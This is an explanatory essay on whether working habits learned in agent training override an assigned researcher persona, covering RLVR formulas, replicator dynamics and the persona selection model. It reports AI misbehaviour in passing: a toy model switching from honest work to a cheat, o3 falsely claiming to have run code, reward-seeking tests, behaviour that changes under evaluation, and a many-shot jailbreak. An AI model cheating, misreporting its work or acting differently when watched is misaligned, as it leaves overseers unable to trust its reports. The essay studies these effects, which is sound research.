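# Do habits learned in agent training override an assigned persona during tool-using work?

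## Personas, AI agents and learned working habits

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. People can steer it with a persona, which is a description of someone for it to act as, such as a patient teacher, a hostile reviewer or a particular scientist. The persona usually goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any request. In conversation, the model acts as that person mostly by talking like them.

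Developers now also run language models as agents. An agent works on a task, such as repairing a program, by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again, often through dozens of steps. Agents have working habits that persist from task to task, such as how much they read before changing anything and how often they run tests. These habits seem to come largely from training that rewards finished, working results. If a developer tells an agent to work like a named researcher, the agent may adopt the researcher's way of working, or it may keep its own and only imitate the researcher's voice. Some people expect the habits to override the persona, others think a well-written persona can govern how the agent works, and others doubt that a mismatch between the two does much harm.

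### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to stop a program from crashing on an empty search. The model first asks to read the file that handles searches. A second program, the harness, opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input. The model then requests an edit, and the harness makes it. When the model asks to run the tests, the harness runs them and reports that two failed and fourteen passed. With those failures in its input, the model requests another edit, and the loop continues until the model writes a message to the user instead of a request. Nothing on the disk changes until the harness runs a tool (University of Texas lecture slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, 2026).

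The harness also decides what text the model receives at each step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex harness assembles that text. Standing instructions and a list of tools come near the top, followed by notes on permissions and the working folder, and then the user's request. The harness adds each tool request and result to the end, leaving the earlier text unchanged. A persona in the standing instructions therefore stays in place, word for word, while the record of work below it grows, sometimes through hundreds of tool calls. When the text nears the model's length limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction. A persona that the user typed into the conversation might then survive only in condensed form.

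Changes to the harness alone can matter a good deal. The Texas slides report a case in which engineers kept the model fixed and reworked the harness, and the score on a set of 89 terminal tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The largest single contribution came from a rule that the agent must run its checks instead of rereading its own code and approving it. For this reason "the agent" means model and harness together. (Some papers call the harness a framework or scaffold.)

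An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and the results it saw. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) separates the trajectory from the outcome, the state of things when the agent stops. A flight-booking agent may end with a message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

Trajectories of similar length can look very different. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared two models in the same harness on a one-line repair. One took 37 actions to read the code, reproduce the bug, make a single edit and check it several times. The other took 36, but it edited repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. Across 19 agents and 500 tasks, they found that the timing of the first edit depended more on the agent than on the task. One agent began editing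 at once whether the repair was small or large, and another waited until about step 9.5 on both. They had only one run per agent and task, so they could not measure how much repeated runs would differ, though such differences have less effect on an average over hundreds of tasks.

A larger study makes it harder to attribute such regularities to chance. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, summarised each of 111 agents by eight features, including its share of reading, its rate of testing and how often it switched between kinds of action. They excluded success rates and tool names. An agent's profile from one half of the code repositories identified the same agent in the other half 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing. The agents did not all face the same mix of tasks, which may account for part of that figure.

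### How training produces the habits

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a large body of existing text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting this text well requires modelling the people in it, because continuing a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum takes some grasp of who is talking. A pretrained model can therefore produce a wide range of characters.

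Developers next train the model so that one character, the Assistant, gives answers that people find helpful and accurate. According to Marks and colleagues, this refines a character the model could already produce and leaves most of its other characters in place. A persona in the system prompt then calls up one of them instead. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The developer sets a task that a program can check, lets the model attempt it many times, and adjusts the model so that attempts which pass become more likely. For coding agents, the check is usually a suite of tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports, a repair passes if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others, and training tasks can use the same kind of check. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026),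 in *PerMix-RLVR*, stress that the reward depends only on the final answer, not on the path or style that led to it. If agents that make their first edit around step nine pass more often, training makes that habit more common without anyone having to teach it. Standard RLVR also uses no persona, so the model forms these habits while acting in its default character.

The stages are less distinct in practice, since some developers mix verifiable rewards with rewards based on human preference. Anthropic, which published the persona selection paper, noted that training after pretraining grew substantially during 2025. It worried that longer and more intensive training of this kind would make models less persona-like, but offered this conjecture as a question for research.

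### Why emulate a researcher

The wish for an emulated researcher, a model set up to work as one particular human researcher would, comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) imagined a powerful model that only predicts, and asked what someone could safely have it predict. Predicting the output of an advanced AI system is dangerous, because that system may be malign and an accurate prediction would reproduce what it does. Predicting people is safer, and the paper's recurring example is predicting the results of humans doing AI safety research. A developer could go further and have a model stand in for named members of its own safety team, let the stand-ins run thousands of experiments, and ask them whether a more capable system can be trusted. Their verdict would be about as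 reliable as the team's own after years of effort, but only if they work as the real people would. Hubinger and colleagues were thinking mainly of pretrained models, and were already unsure whether a model still counts as a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### What counts as an override

An override occurs when the persona implies an action different from the agent's trained habit, the model is capable of that action, and the agent follows the habit instead. Several other failures look much the same to an observer.

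A persona might describe a researcher as curious, rigorous and fond of cricket. This description gives no guidance on when to make a first edit, so an agent that edits at its usual point hasn't overridden the persona. "Rigorous" might suggest more reading, more testing, or neither, and careful readers could disagree. In a fair experiment, the experimenters write down beforehand what the persona implies for each habit under study.

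An agent may also fail to act as its persona would because it lacks the ability, rather than because of a learned habit. Mehtiyev and Assunção found twelve bugs with short repairs that none of their 19 agents fixed. The best agents located the right file every time, but in ten of the twelve cases they misjudged where in the program the repair belonged or how far it should reach. An agent playing an engineer famous for finding root causes would presumably fail on those bugs too, because it would misjudge the program's structure. For simple conduct, a plain instruction can test whether the agent has the ability. If it reads for forty steps when told to without a persona, but doesn't under a persona that clearly calls for the same conduct, the cause is something other than lack of ability.

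A persona can also fade during a run. An agent with a patient persona might read carefully before its first edit, but by the third bug return to its habit of editing almost immediately. The persona description is unchanged, but a lot of tool output now separates it from the model's next choice. Averaging the habit over the whole run would not distinguish fading from an override, but plotting it over time would. A reminder late in the run should also revive a faded persona, but have much less effect if the habit had dominated from the start.

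A persona that calls for different conduct may change an agent's actions, only its wording, or neither. An agent whose persona "never touches code before understanding it" might really read for longer. It might state this principle in its messages but still edit at step nine as usual. Or it might act and write just as it would have without the persona. A change in wording alone is the most troublesome result for anyone who judges an emulation by what it writes, because the messages will look right.

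Success rates do not help tell these cases apart. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. In 58 pairs, the two agents still differed reliably on at least three of six measures of how they worked. An agent given a persona could therefore have the same success rate as before whether it kept its habits or worked quite differently.

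### A worked example of the gap closed

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher, the original, takes 40 steps on average before making a first edit. (Arriving at such a figure is hard in itself, since the original may never have worked with an agent's tools.) The agent takes 9 steps with no persona and 11 with a persona describing the researcher. The gap closed is the distance the persona moved the agent, as a fraction of the whole distance from the agent's default to the original:

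gap closed = (persona − default) / (original − default) = (11 − 9) / (40 − 9) = 2/31, or about 6%.

A value of 0% means that the persona changed nothing, and 100% means that the agent reached the original's average. A negative value means that the agent moved away from that average. The default of 9 steps is realistic, because Mehtiyev and Assunção report 9.4 and 9.5 steps for two strong agents. The measure suits only habits on which the agent and the original clearly differ. If the original had averaged 10 steps, the same two-step shift would have produced a meaningless value of 200%.

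The formula's result depends on the run without a persona. An experimenter who knew only the 11 and the 40 could tell that the emulation falls short, but not whether the persona had any effect. The persona would have closed 24% of the gap if the default were 2, but none of it if the default were 11.

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the papers of 217 AI researchers to test whether a model can reason about a new research problem as a given researcher did. Another model graded the match on a five-point scale. Llama 3.1 scored 3.22 with no research history to draw on, 3.13 with the researcher's own earlier work, and 2.94 with a different researcher's work. Without the no-history condition, the scores would have suggested that the right history improves the match. The right history did bring a small gain on some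 finer measures, such as avoiding methods the researcher had criticised (3.32 against 3.20 with no history). The test covers written reasoning without tools, so it is relevant here only to experimental design.

A shift from 9 steps to 11 may also be noise, because agents behave differently from one run to the next. Anthropic recommends several trials of each task for this reason. Badertdinov and Golubev measured this variation by splitting repeated runs of one agent into two halves and comparing them as though they came from different agents. The halves appeared to differ on at least one of six measures in 30.5% of comparisons, but on three or more in only 0.78%. A small change in one habit is therefore weak evidence that a persona had an effect, while a change in several habits at once is much stronger evidence.

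The researcher's behavior also varies. A single run with its first edit at step 11 could be mistaken for the researcher's work if their first edit came anywhere between steps 8 and 90, depending on the problem, but not if it always came between steps 35 and 45. Comparing one half of the researcher's record with the other accounts for this variation. Suppose that the first edit comes at step 34 on average in one half and step 46 in the other. An emulation that averaged 34 would have closed 81% of the gap to the overall average of 40, while exactly matching the average for half of the researcher's work. Requiring it to close the remaining 19% would demand more consistency than the researcher has.

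## The case that learned habits override the persona

People who expect an emulated researcher to close only a few percent of the gap mostly reason from how training works. RLVR rewards results regardless of which character the model was playing, so a way of working that passes tests more often may eventually become so probable that a paragraph in the system prompt cannot change it. The persona's tone should persist better, because it seldom affects whether the tests pass.

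The premise about the reward holds up well in practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes training a coding and agent model on more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. On command-line tasks, scripts inspected the agent's files, checked its computed values or timed its program. Reflection required that these scripts not assume any particular implementation. On software repairs, a second model checked passing code for signs of cheating, and a submission that cheated earned nothing. The second model examined the code and the tests, so an agent lost its reward for cheating but not for acting out of character.

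### A formula for how training shifts styles

Oh and colleagues turn the premise into a formula. They treat each attempt as having a style, such as reading everything before editing, and a sequence of reasoning steps that leads to the answer. They had mathematics problems in mind, but the steps could just as well include an agent's tool actions. After training, the probability of a style is

π\*(s | c) ∝ π_ref(s | c) · [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ(s, x)]

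The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the task, and c is the whole prompt. In standard RLVR the prompt is the task alone. In training with personas it is the task plus a persona.
- s is a style of working.
- π_ref(s | c) is the probability that the model adopts style s on that prompt before this stage of training.
- μ(s, x) is the success rate of the model, again before this stage, when it works on task x in style s.
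- β sets the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. A small β means a weak penalty.
- π\*(s | c) is the probability of the style once training has found the best balance between reward and penalty.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, one divides each style's value by the total over all styles.

The square bracket follows from the objective of this kind of training, which is to maximise the pass rate minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The best solution multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by e^(1/β), leaves the failing attempts alone, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. In a style with success rate μ, a fraction μ of the attempts gets the multiplier. Before rescaling, this multiplies the style's total probability by μ · e^(1/β) + (1 − μ), which is the square bracket with its terms reordered.

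The persona can raise a style's starting probability, but after that the probability rises or falls according to how often the style succeeds, because the bracketed term does not include the persona.

### A slow persona under the formula

In an invented example, a persona prompt gives a slow, careful style an 80% probability and the default style 20%. The slow style succeeds in 30% of attempts and the default style in 90%. With β at 0.2, the multiplier e^(1/β) is e^5, or about 148.4.

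| Style | Probability before | Success rate | Bracket | Probability × bracket | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | 0.3 | 45.2 | 36.2 | 57.5% |
| Default | 20% | 0.9 | 133.7 | 26.7 | 42.5% |

The slow style becomes less common but remains more common than the default. If the first edit comes at step 40 in the slow style and at step 9 in the default, the share of that 31-step gap that is closed falls from 80% to 57.5%.

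Weakening the penalty hardly changes this. As β goes to zero, the bracket becomes proportional to the success rate, so we compare 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the slow style with 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the default, and the slow style settles at about 57.1%. This is also the probability that an attempt was slow, given that it passed. The odds on the slow style can fall by at most a factor of three, because the default succeeds three times as often, and here they fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3. A style disappears only if it almost never succeeds, and a slow style with a success rate of 0.85 would keep about 79%.

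The formula therefore predicts that training weakens the persona without erasing it. Training also improves the model within each style. By the same calculation, slow attempts that passed 30% of the time before training pass about 98% of the time afterward, because training has made the failing ones rare. Switching to the default would then gain little.

A more basic difficulty in applying the result to ordinary agents is that the 80% in the example comes from a persona in the training prompts, and standard RLVR has none. Oh and colleagues proposed adding personas to those prompts, in a method called PerMix-RLVR, and their formula covers both methods. But the 57.5% prediction is for a model that has trained with the persona.

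### Many updates without a fixed starting point

The formula gives the end state of training that stays tied to one earlier model. If nothing holds the model near its starting point, a style can lose far more. The standard description of that situation is the replicator equation, which biologists developed to follow how variants spread through a population. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) writes it in a convenient form and credits earlier economists and physicists with showing that the same equation describes learning by trial and error:

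d/dt ln x_i = f_i − f̄

Here x_i is the share of variant i, f_i is its fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. For an agent in training, x_i can stand for the share of attempts in a given style and f_i for that style's success rate. If a style succeeds more often than average, its share of attempts grows, and that growth compounds.

For the two styles in the example, the logarithm of the slow-to-default ratio changes at a rate of 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. The ratio starts at 4 and equals 4 · e^(−0.6t) after time t, where the unit of time depends on the size of each update. The slow style's share falls from 80% to about 17% at t = 5 and about 1% at t = 10, and it keeps falling. A smaller disadvantage has the same effect if training lasts long enough. With success rates of 0.88 and 0.90, the slow style would reach 1% at about t = 300.

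Only this version of the argument predicts a real override, and it requires the gap in success rates to last. If practice makes the slow style as successful as the default, the pressure stops, as it nearly does in the formula from Oh and colleagues. Developers have a reason to choose tasks that keep the gap open, though they probably don't intend that effect. Reflection removed software tasks that a reference model already solved reliably, because an agent learns little from them. An agent trained mostly on tasks it still sometimes fails will keep getting tasks where its style affects whether it succeeds.

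We can't tell from either equation which style succeeds more often. If reading for forty steps leads to better repairs, training will make agents read for forty steps, and it will conflict little with the persona of a patient researcher. The argument applies only to a researcher's habits that don't help the agent pass automatic checks within its limits on time and steps.

### Traits that only accompany success

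A habit can also spread without contributing to success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this trait hitchhiking, and they describe it with the Price equation, another import from evolutionary biology. Writing h for how strongly an attempt shows some trait, the change in the average level of the trait over one update is

ΔT = Cov(ω, h) + E[ω · Δh]

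T is the average of h over all attempts, each weighted by its probability. The weight ω is an attempt's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when the attempts that became more likely also tend to show the trait. The last term covers changes in an attempt's score during training, which can happen when the trait is a pattern inside the network. It is zero for traits visible in the attempt itself, such as a to-do list, because the same attempt gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it.

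Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 pass. It tends to write a to-do list when it has already understood the bug, so a list appears in 30 of the passing attempts and only 10 of the failing ones. The lists don't affect whether an attempt passes. An update then makes each passing attempt 1.2 times as likely and each failing attempt 0.8 times as likely. The share of attempts with a list rises from 40% to 0.30 × 1.2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 44%. The increase of 0.04 is the covariance between having a list and the multiplier. Lists become more common even though they aren't rewarded directly, and further updates can continue the rise while the correlation lasts.

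Soubki and colleagues first checked this on a policy small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They kept the reward fixed and varied only how common an irrelevant trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with an action's quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action had the trait at the start, it could not spread, even if it would have correlated with reward.

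They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. Over 100 updates, models that saw correct suggestions at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong suggestion in a separate set of 512 questions. The changes they calculated from the Price equation closely matched the changes they measured.

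This is good evidence that rewarding correct answers can teach a model a habit that nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence that useless habits spread, because following the suggestions had some use. A suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so a model that is weak at arithmetic gains by following it. The Price equation is an accounting identity that holds for any update. Researchers can use it to track a working habit through training, but they still have to find out which habits are correlated with passing, and why.

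An agent emulating a person may keep some habits that have no practical justification but are still hard to remove. For example, an agent playing a researcher who never writes to-do lists might write them anyway, even though the work would not suffer without them.

### When two ways of working earn the same reward

Training can even entrench a habit that has no correlation with success. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a model chooses between three actions, two of which earn the same high reward and the third less. Whichever of the two good actions was more likely at the start pulls further ahead. This happens because a common training method pushes each action in proportion to both its advantage over the average and how often the model tries it. The two good actions have equal advantages, so the one the model tries more often gets the larger push and becomes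 more frequent still.

Under the replicator equation, by contrast, the ratio between two equally successful styles stays the same. Which description better fits a real language model is an empirical question, and Geodesic warns that its toy models don't prove that the same effects occur in one. But if they do, a default way of working could crowd out an equally good alternative. For example, an agent might pass as many tests after reading for nine steps as after reading for forty, and it would still drift towards nine because it started nearer to nine.

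Chance matters in these simulations too. When Geodesic based each update on a small sample of attempts, runs that started from an even split between the two good actions ended far apart, depending on which action the model happened to try early on. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, found a similar effect in a small language model. Zhong trained the same model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. The model rated its own answers, using one rating question in 30 runs and a different one in the other 30. All 60 runs ended somewhat differently. The resulting characters ranged from one that claimed human-like feelings to one that produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. However, the model was choosing its own rewards, so unlike RLVR, the experiment had no fixed standard of success.

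A style that starts with an advantage can still be replaced if another style earns more reward. Geodesic also simulated a choice between honest work, which succeeds 80% of the time, and a cheat that always works. A model that began with little tendency to cheat first got better at honest work, then switched to the cheat with more training. By analogy, a patient style could last through a short training run but be replaced during a long one.

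### Varied training and general habits

One might hope that varied training would keep an agent flexible. The opposite could happen, because variety gives an advantage to whatever works everywhere. *Physics of RL*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets this out in a toy model with many training environments, each a kind of task with its own reward. In every environment the model can either use a general strategy or rely on local skill, and its expected reward is

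p · (success of the general strategy) + (1 − p) · (success of local skill)

where p is the probability that it uses the general strategy. Both kinds of success improve with practice. What the model learns in one environment can also transfer to others.

Suppose the general strategy starts with a higher success rate and transfers well, while local skills hardly transfer. Practice in any environment then strengthens the general strategy in all of them, but improves local skills only in that environment. With enough environments the general strategy takes over, even if the model almost never used it at first. The rarer it was at first, the more environments this takes. *Physics of RL* finds that the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when the strategy's initial frequency and the number of environments are plotted on logarithmic scales. The essay describes some of its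 assumptions as strong and unrealistic, such as sorting every attempt into exactly two kinds.

The essay's main example of a general strategy is reward-seeking: reasoning about what will earn reward and then doing it. A footnote adds other patterns of reasoning that earn reward in a large enough part of training. Several working habits seem to fit: running whatever checks are available, reading error messages closely, trying again after a failure, and always leaving a finished result. Unlike knowing the quirks of one testing tool, each of these habits helps as much with a database repair as with a statistics script.

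Persistence is an especially good example of a learned habit because of how developers choose training tasks. Reflection kept a terminal task only if a reference solution earned full reward in all five runs and a script that did nothing earned zero. It also discarded tasks that a strong model failed to solve within a set number of attempts. The remaining tasks covered 182 subject domains, and nearly all of them could be solved. An agent that stopped halfway to report that the question wasn't worth pursuing would presumably have earned nothing on any of them. Human researchers often abandon questions, in many cases rightly, and they also put work aside for a week or ask a colleague. Training like this doesn't reward these habits, so an emulated researcher may well lack them.

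It is less clear whether general strategies do take over in real training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that tracking the grader increases reward under almost any reward function. It tested for this reward-seeking in four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run without safety training. Each version was taught, through made-up documents, that its grader liked one thing and that another authority, such as its users, liked something else, to see which of the two it would try to please. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking ought to be one of the easiest general strategies for training to favour, so its absence from Olmo 3 is evidence against assuming that such strategies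 take over automatically.

Better measurements may be coming. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, and the team has tested it on several training set-ups. The team focuses on traits such as deception, but why agents edit early or test so often is the same kind of question.

### From prompts without a persona to prompts with one

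All of this describes how habits spread on prompts like those in training. An emulation uses a different kind of prompt, so the argument holds only if the habits carry over to it.

Oh and colleagues note that in standard RLVR, the model learns which styles succeed while working in its default styles. A persona may call up a style that the model rarely or never tried in training, so training had little chance to make that style less likely. They therefore draw a persona at random for each training problem. Varying the tasks does not achieve the same thing. Reflection varied its terminal tasks by subject, by properties such as constraints and deliverables, and by the style of the instructions. Those styles reflect how different users phrase a request, and a model can learn to handle all of them while playing the same character.

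There is reason to expect many habits from agent training to carry over when a model is assigned a persona. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) summarises a common assumption that tendencies spread more between tasks that are more similar. A coding task with a persona is very similar to one without, because the tools, error messages and test results are the same and only a few lines at the top of the prompt differ.

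But those few lines might matter most. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an account in which training strengthens patterns of computation that particular contexts can switch on. A failed test might be enough to trigger a habit of editing again, or the habit might also require the model to be acting as the Assistant, its default character. Marks and colleagues' view that training refines the Assistant and leaves most other characters in place would favour the second possibility.

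Training without personas rewards both versions equally, because they produce the same actions. Geodesic simulated a similar case, with two motives that lead to identical behaviour in training and opposite behaviour outside it. The motive that was more common at the start tended to win, and behaviour during training looked the same whichever won. If habits work this way, observing an agent without a persona cannot show how it will behave with one.

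Learned habits can override a persona even if only part of training's effect on the log odds carries over to prompts with a persona. In the replicator example, the persona favours the slow style by 4 to 1, and ten units of training would divide those odds by e^6, or about 400, if the effect carried over in full.

| Share of the training effect that carries over | Probability of the slow style under the persona |
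|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 1% |

These figures are based on the invented success rates, but they show how much the result depends on the amount of training. After a long run, the persona's slow style becomes the less common one even if only a quarter of the effect carries over. Under the formula from Oh and colleagues, the odds fall by a factor of three at most, so the slow style remains in the majority even if the whole effect carries over.

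An experimenter could measure the carry-over directly by testing a model from just before and just after RLVR on the same tasks, with and without the persona. If the odds of early editing rose by the same factor under both prompts, the habit would have carried over in full. Soubki and colleagues already compared versions of a model on held-out questions, although these were of the same kind as the training questions. The persona experiment would need only a different set of prompts.

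## The case that a persona can govern the work

Some people think a persona can govern an agent's actions as well as its tone. They expect working habits to belong mainly to the Assistant persona, so a model playing a different persona could work differently. The best-developed reason to take this view seriously is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026.

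### Training as evidence about a character

On this account, a model has a probability distribution over characters after pretraining, including many possible versions of the Assistant, such as helpful, rude or manipulative ones. Each training example then acts as evidence, raising the probability of every version that would have responded that way and lowering the probability of the rest. The result is still a distribution, so the system prompt and the conversation can shift it further.

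Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts out with an 80% probability that the Assistant is patient and a 20% probability that it is brisk. A patient Assistant would edit early on 30% of tasks and a brisk one on 90%, so each early edit that training rewards triples the odds that the Assistant is brisk. After four such edits, the probability that it is patient falls to about 5%. This doesn't affect how the model plays a particular epidemiologist, because no training example involved the epidemiologist. In its purest form, the persona selection model therefore implies that none of the habit carries over to the epidemiologist.

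The same reasoning applies during a run. One well-known attack fills a prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues argue that it works because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. An agent's own record may have a similar effect. If an agent with a patient persona makes early edits when fixing its first two bugs, the model's input contains two pieces of evidence that this character edits early.

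### The evidence for the model

Much of the evidence comes from training that had broader effects than intended. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code for simple tasks, and in unrelated conversations it began to express a wish to harm people. They also trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would respond that way. Training on the same code doesn't make the model broadly malicious when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request doesn't imply malice.

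Hua and colleagues (2025) report the result closest to a working habit. They trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when told it was being evaluated. So a description of how a character codes can change how a model codes, at least after training on many such documents. A persona prompt is far shorter than that training material. A type hint is also a feature of the finished code, whereas a habit such as reading for forty steps has to last through a long series of choices. These experiments also taught models from written text, whereas RLVR trains them on their own attempts.

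Some odd behaviour also seems to come from imitating human characters. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, which it doesn't have. Training is unlikely to have rewarded this claim, but a human programmer might well make it. The example is awkward for anyone who wants a model to emulate a researcher, though, because o3 had picked up how people talk about their work without doing any of it.

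Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and both training data and system prompts shifted the model along them. If working habits are represented similarly, a persona prompt could directly counteract the effects of training. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those learned later, which would make the evidence look too favourable.

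A commenter on the forum version of the post objected that the theory would have seemed to fit many of these results even if they had gone the other way. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed friendly after the training would also have seemed to support the theory. A co-author replied that the code in question looked deliberately harmful, and that the opposite result with the bird names would have been very hard to explain. The co-author seems to be right about the birds. But the objection is stronger for working habits, because a defender of the theory could explain either outcome. If an emulated researcher keeps the Assistant's habits, the defender can always say that the model was playing a version of the Assistant.

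### From the Assistant's traits to a researcher's habits

Getting from this theory to a researcher who works in character takes several steps, and Marks and colleagues state only some of them.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A model learns in pretraining to simulate many people, including their goals and dispositions. | Marks and colleagues |
| Post-training refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI assistant behaves. | Marks and colleagues |
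| Persistence and constant testing are traits of the Assistant. | Inference |
| A persona prompt makes the model play someone other than the Assistant. | Partly inference; they say that context shifts the distribution over versions of the Assistant |
| The model knows how that person works and can act on it with tools. | Inference |

The third step is a natural extension, since Marks and colleagues count preferences and personality among the things that post-training refines. But their example of tool calls complicates it. No character in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, so on their account the model learns that the Assistant knows it. An emulated researcher needs that syntax too, so something the model learned as the Assistant must pass to other characters. The argument holds only if the skill passes and the habits do not. That is possible, as a skilled actor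 can play a clumsy person, but the skill and the habits always appear together in agent training, so the model gets no practice in separating them.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues provide evidence on the fourth step in *Many Are My Names* (2026). They broke down the internal activity of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, into thousands of recurring patterns called features. They then compared the features active when the model answered as the Assistant, when it played one of four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and when it wrote a story. At three depths in the network, the personas shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the Assistant, while the stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. An assigned persona thus seems to be built on top of the Assistant, whereas a character in a story is mostly separate from it.

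This makes a complete switch of habits less likely. But the study used emotional conversations with very short replies and no tools, so the shared features may all be unrelated to working habits. It could also have missed the most relevant features, because Danilov and colleagues discarded those that were about equally active in every setting. A habit that appears whoever is speaking would probably show up as a feature of that kind.

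The last step depends on what the model knows about the person. Its pretraining data may include a researcher's papers and talks, but seldom the order in which they opened files or how long they read before changing anything. Without that record, the model has to infer the habits from similar people or from the Assistant. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the advice given by a sceptical character and a warm one on the same model. Both recommended documenting the evidence and then escalating to a manager, and the sceptical one added some strategic contingencies.

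Even if all five steps hold, the persona can fail at two different points. *R²A* (2026) separates the choice of character from how well the model carries it out. For a finite list of characters, its formula becomes

P(τ | x, p) = Σ_z q(z | x, p) · P(τ | x, z)

where x is the task and its context, p is the persona text, z is the character that the model selects, and τ is the trajectory. The term q is the probability of selecting each character, and the last term is the probability of the trajectory once the model is playing that character.

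In the earlier example, the default agent makes its first edit at step 9 and the original at step 40. If the model selects the researcher in 60% of runs, plays the part perfectly in those runs, and otherwise works as the Assistant, the average first edit comes at step 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 9 = 27.6, which closes 60% of the gap. A model that always selects the researcher but plays the part imperfectly could have the same average, but its runs would probably form one cluster, while the first model's would form two. Better persona wording might fix a failure to select the researcher, but it would help less if the model has selected the right character and still can't keep from editing.

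### Habits that belong to no character

This case assumes that training acts mainly on characters. The main objection is that strong reinforcement learning may build dispositions that belong to no character and stay active whichever persona the model takes on. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post, grants that weak reinforcement learning may look like persona selection, because it rewards familiar qualities such as care and concision. It argues that with strong reinforcement learning, "the persona frame completely breaks", and asks where the change happens and how anyone could measure it.

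Marks and colleagues accept that training can in principle produce goal-seeking that doesn't come from a persona. Networks that start from random values and train only by reinforcement learning, without any human games, have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, so whatever pursues victory in them can't be a human character. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect language models to be different. The first is that post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already had. The evidence for this conflicts, since models struggled to learn new encryption schemes in one experiment, but small models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch in another. The second is that a pretrained model already has machinery for simulating people with goals, and adapting it is easier than building something new. They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows and are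 unsure about the second. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they did not notice their account becoming a worse guide to behaviour.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how complete the persona selection model is, and say they are uncertain which is closest to the truth. At one extreme, the underlying network has its own goals and only play-acts the Assistant. At the other, the network is like an operating system with no goals, and everything purposeful comes from the characters it runs. In between, a simple mechanism chooses which character to run.

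Even on the operating-system view, trained habits could override a persona. On that view, training may add lightweight changes that affect every character, such as a filter that removes sexual content. A tendency to run the tests after each edit could be one of these changes. It would affect the emulated researcher as much as the Assistant, without requiring a hidden agent. On the intermediate view, a failed test might switch the model back to the Assistant.

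One of their own experiments suggests that traits do carry over between characters. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide between a probability problem and a request for help with mass poisoning. The model wrote "heads", which led to the harmless problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants it favoured whichever result led to the task that the Assistant prefers, while the pretrained version of the same model was close to even. A strong aversion to helping with murder might carry over more readily than a preference for early edits, but the experiment shows that training on the Assistant's responses can also change how the model writes the user's text.

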